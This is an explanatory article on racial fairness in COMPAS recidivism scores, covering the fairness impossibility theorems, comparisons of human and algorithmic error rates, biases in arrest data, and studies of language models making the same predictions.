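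If a person has to make the final decision, feedback on outcomes may help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Combinations tended to do better in experiments where people were told the outcomes. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they did not. This evidence is tentative because it compares studies that may differ in other ways. Lin and colleagues have suggested that courts could create such feedback by having judges record their own risk estimates and regularly telling them what happened.

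## What do the study and its language-model follow-up say about racial fairness?

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS tended to overstate the risk of black defendants and understate the risk of white defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

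Northpointe answered with a different standard, under which a score is fair if it means about the same risk for defendants of any race. COMPAS roughly met this standard. Among those with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures are correct and come from the same file.

### Why an imperfect score can't meet both standards

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. In ProPublica's file, this was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

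Suppose one group of 100 people has 50 reoffenders and another group of 100 has 40. A tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group, it flags 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend and 20 don't, so it flags 40% of the 50 non-reoffenders. In the second group, it flags 40 people, of whom 24 reoffend and 16 don't, so it flags 27% of the 60 non-reoffenders. The tool meets Northpointe's standard exactly, but non-reoffenders in the first group are one and a half times as likely to be flagged.

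The general relation is

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × D/(1 − D) × (1 − false negative rate),

where p is the base rate and D is the false discovery rate, the share of yes predictions that are wrong. If D is the same in two groups and p is not, then the false positive rates, the false negative rates or both must differ.

Chouldechova calculated that removing the gap in false positives in Broward County, while keeping a high score's meaning the same for black and white defendants, would require the tool to miss about 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%. The alternative is to let a high score mean different levels of risk in different groups, for instance by using separate cut-offs. She thinks this may be the better choice in some cases.

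Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that needs no cut-off. They considered scores that are probabilities and set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-reoffenders. Call the reoffenders' average y and the non-reoffenders' average x. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

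p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, or x = p(1 + x − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, this can hold in both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. So any imperfect score must break at least one of the conditions unless the base rates are equal. The theorem applies to human judgment as well as software.

The gap can still harm black defendants. If a high score added 100 days in jail, then at ProPublica's error rates black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 21 more days on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Differences in defendants' records explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova found that among non-reoffenders, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge.

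### People made the same kind of unequal errors

Dressel and Farid's workers made errors in much the same pattern as COMPAS, even when they did not know the defendant's race. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives Dressel and Farid's published error rates. The table lists them alongside ProPublica's rates and those from the 2018 study, which counts tied votes as a yes.

| Predictions | False positives, black | False positives, white | False negatives, black | False negatives, white |
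|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, full file | 45% | 23% | 28% | 48% |
| COMPAS, Dressel and Farid | 40% | 25% | 31% | 48% |
| People, Dressel and Farid | 37% | 27% | 29% | 40% |
| COMPAS, 2018 study, main text | 39% | 31% | 26% | 40% |
| COMPAS, 2018 study, appendix | 43% | 24% | 31% | 50% |
| No-race Human score, appendix | 41% | 36% | 25% | 38% |
| With-race Human score, appendix | 48% | 31% | 24% | 36% |

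The main-text figures for COMPAS imply an eight-point gap in false positives, whereas the gap is between 15 and 21 points in every other source. The appendix averages its rates over ten test sets, so small differences are normal, but not one this large.

The main-text table most likely has its columns in the wrong order for black and white defendants. For black defendants, the column labeled as the with-race Human score implies error rates of 41% and 30%, almost exactly what Dressel and Farid published for COMPAS. For white defendants, the column labeled as the no-race Human score implies 25% and 50%, which also fits COMPAS. The error reverses the comparison of racial gaps. As printed, the workers who did not know the defendant's race had a gap of 20 points, far wider than COMPAS's. In the likely order, COMPAS had a gap of about 16 points and those workers had one of about eight.

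People may therefore have spread their false positives somewhat more evenly than COMPAS did, but partly by wrongly flagging more white defendants. They still made more of these mistakes about black defendants. The gap remained even though the workers weren't told a defendant's race. They could see prior convictions and age, which they weighed most heavily, and the base rates differed between the groups.

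Telling workers a defendant's race had a small effect on their scores. Tan and colleagues trained a decision tree on the difference between the Human scores given with and without race, and it split first on race. White defendants scored 0.16 points lower when workers knew their race, and everyone else scored 0.14 points higher. Each yes vote is worth half a point, so each shift is about a third of one vote. Tan and colleagues warn that different workers took part in the two versions, and that the effect might grow or shrink if the same people did both. But a harsher set of workers would have raised everyone's scores, so the shifts in opposite directions suggest that race itself played some part.

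In the appendix, the racial gap in the workers' false positive rates was five percentage points when they weren't told defendants' race and 17 when they were. When the votes are nearly even, a change of even a fraction of a vote can move a defendant over the cut-off. But these rates varied by four to seven points between test sets, and Dressel and Farid found no significant effect of race on fairness, so this is weak evidence that knowing defendants' race made the workers less fair.

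The hybrids did not clearly help any racial group. Among black defendants, the best hybrid had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the no-race Human score. Among white defendants, the best hybrid had 0.75 and the with-race Human score 0.74. For the small group of other defendants, the figures were 0.76 and 0.73, with standard deviations of about 0.15. When COMPAS and the people disagreed about white defendants, choosing between their predictions at random did slightly better than any hybrid.

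Tan and colleagues wrote that race was not their main focus, but they suggested that a hybrid could help to overcome the biases of people and algorithms if those biases differ. In this data the biases were too similar for averaging to cancel them, because both predictors wrongly flagged black defendants more often and missed white reoffenders more often. One direct hybrid, which used COMPAS, the no-race Human score and the facts about each defendant, had false positive rates of 47% for black defendants and 22% for white ones, a wider gap than COMPAS had alone. A model that used only the facts had rates of 52% and 22%. Much of the imbalance would therefore probably remain if a court replaced COMPAS with another model trained on the same records.

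### What the arrest records leave out

All of these error rates use arrests as a proxy for crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If the police are more likely to catch offenders in one group than in another, comparing the groups' error rates can be misleading.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, but police watch the second group less and arrest only 30 of its reoffenders, compared with 40 in the first. A perfect predictor of crime would flag all 50 in each group. If reoffending were measured by arrests, the predictor would have 10 false positives among the 60 people not arrested in the first group (17%) and 20 among the 70 in the second (29%), so it would look biased against the second group. A perfect predictor of arrests would pass every test in the Kleinberg theorem,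 even though it would rate the first group as riskier when both groups reoffended at the same rate.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of poor communities and people of color may raise these groups' arrest rates. Unlike random errors, errors in arrest data that depend on race could make either human or COMPAS predictions look fairer than they are, and a larger sample from the same county would not fix that.

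Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), extended this criticism to the use of such files for testing fairness methods. They argued that these data sets contain many measurement errors, and that little can be learned about real outcomes from results on them because courts use the tools differently. They also listed problems with the other columns: someone else usually records a defendant's race, racial categories are unstable, and criminal histories may themselves be racially biased. The Broward County file uses the race entered by the sheriff's office. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports their advice not to use COMPAS data to demonstrate new fairness methods, because results without context could mislead the debate on criminal justice.

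This criticism applies less to the 2018 study than to a paper that proposes a fairer algorithm. The study didn't need the arrest records to find that people and COMPAS disagreed about roughly a third of the defendants. It did need them to judge which of the two was right and to calculate all the error rates by race. Both predictors also relied on prior convictions, so if past policing was uneven, it affected the predictions as well as the outcomes used to check them.

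The surplus of reoffenders that Barenstein found in ProPublica's file affects the two sides of the dispute differently. Barenstein's correction lowers the base rate from 51% to 43% for black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white ones. The false positive rates don't change, because they involve only non-reoffenders and the mistake added none, so ProPublica's main finding stands. But among people with a medium or high score, the share who reoffended falls from 63% to 55% for black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white ones. Northpointe used the same faulty file in its defense and did not notice the problem.

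Dressel and Farid's sample has the same surplus, so the 2018 study's false discovery rates are probably too low and its false omission rates too high.

### Language models and the same 1,000 defendants

In an October 2024 paper, revised in 2025, Tan and Adebayo studied these defendants again with Keri Mallari, Kori Inkpen, Martin Wells and Albert Gordo. They asked three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo, to make the predictions. Each model read the same description as the workers and answered the same yes-or-no question, in one version with the defendant's race and in another without it. The researchers ran each version three times.

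Mallari and colleagues emphasized agreement because it does not depend on the arrest records. The models' answers matched those of the majority of the workers for 83% to 87% of defendants, but matched COMPAS for only 60% to 67%. People and COMPAS agreed on 69%. The models were understandably closer to the people, since both had only the short description while COMPAS had its questionnaire. The agreement does not show that the models reasoned as people do.

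All three models predicted reoffending more often than it occurred, and more often than either people or COMPAS did. The excess was largest for Hispanic defendants, then white, then black. Black defendants still received the most predictions of reoffending, almost 50% more than white or Hispanic defendants. Reoffenders were overrepresented in the sample, which probably makes the excess look smaller than it was.

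The models were no more accurate than the workers. On average they came within two percentage points of COMPAS, and the best nearly matched it, but only when they knew the defendant's race. Knowing the race had no consistent effect on accuracy. For Hispanic defendants, it made GPT-4o and Llama more accurate and Mistral less accurate. Earlier work by Ganguli and others found that race had no significant effect on a Claude model's accuracy.

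The researchers then added the workers' decision, COMPAS's assessment or both to the description, presenting the workers' decision as the judgment of experts. Accuracy rose for every model and racial group, and COMPAS's assessment helped more than the workers' decision. With this help, the models were more accurate than people about white and Hispanic defendants, but not about black defendants. They also went from predicting reoffending too often to predicting it too rarely. The gain is consistent with COMPAS containing information that the short description lacks. But a model can also improve by copying a slightly more accurate predictor, so doing better than the unaided model is not a demanding test.

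### Photos and instructions not to discriminate

In an earlier experiment, Mallari and others matched the defendants with photographs of unrelated volunteers of similar demographics. Human workers who saw the photos predicted less reoffending. In the new study, GPT-4o and Llama, the two models that could process images, received the same photos. The models also generally predicted reoffending less often when given the photos, and their accuracy rose for white and Hispanic defendants. For black defendants, GPT-4o's accuracy did not change and Llama's fell.

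A blank placeholder image had nearly the same effect, and so did photos matched at random. The researchers concluded that the presence of an image affected the answers much more than its content did. However, because GPT-4o refused most requests that included a photo, the researchers told the models, only in the photo experiments, that they were a judge deciding how likely a person was to reoffend. They gave the same instruction with the placeholder, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an image from the effect of being told to act as a judge.

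The team also tried telling the models that discrimination was illegal and that they should ignore characteristics such as race, an instruction that had reduced discrimination in a Claude model. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Llama predicted reoffending far less often, and its accuracy fell in almost every setting. Mistral became more accurate about white defendants and less accurate about black ones. The instruction also made refusals more common, and the models refused more often when the defendant was black or Hispanic. A court could not assume that an instruction that makes one model fairer will do the same for another.

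Dressel and Farid had reported no sufficient evidence that telling workers a defendant's race affected overall accuracy or fairness. Mallari and colleagues revised this result in the follow-up. They analyzed Hispanic defendants separately, which the original paper had not done, and found that knowing the race changed human decisions about them by roughly 6%, a change they call significant. But defendants who were neither black nor white made up only about 9% of the sample by the 2018 study's count, so 6% of the Hispanic defendants is around five people. The finding is a good reason to study more than two groups, but a larger sample would have to confirm the effect.

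Mallari and colleagues concluded that language models are not suitable for predicting reoffending, and stressed that studying this use did not mean condoning it. They had kept the workers' wording, and noted that a prompt written for language models might work better. Much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. A newer model might follow instructions more reliably or overpredict less, but it would still have only a few facts about each defendant.

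*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) suggests that language models newer than the 2024 ones can still be sensitive to irrelevant details. The researchers used ProPublica's data to write 300 short cases for GPT-5.2. They changed only the defendant's name or race in 200 cases, and the source of the risk assessment or the framing of the question in the rest. For every kind of change, GPT-5.2 reversed its decisions more often on these cases than a pool of 11 models had on invented ones. Because both the models and the cases differed, this doesn't show that real records cause more bias. The reversal rate also doesn't measure whether the decisions are correct.
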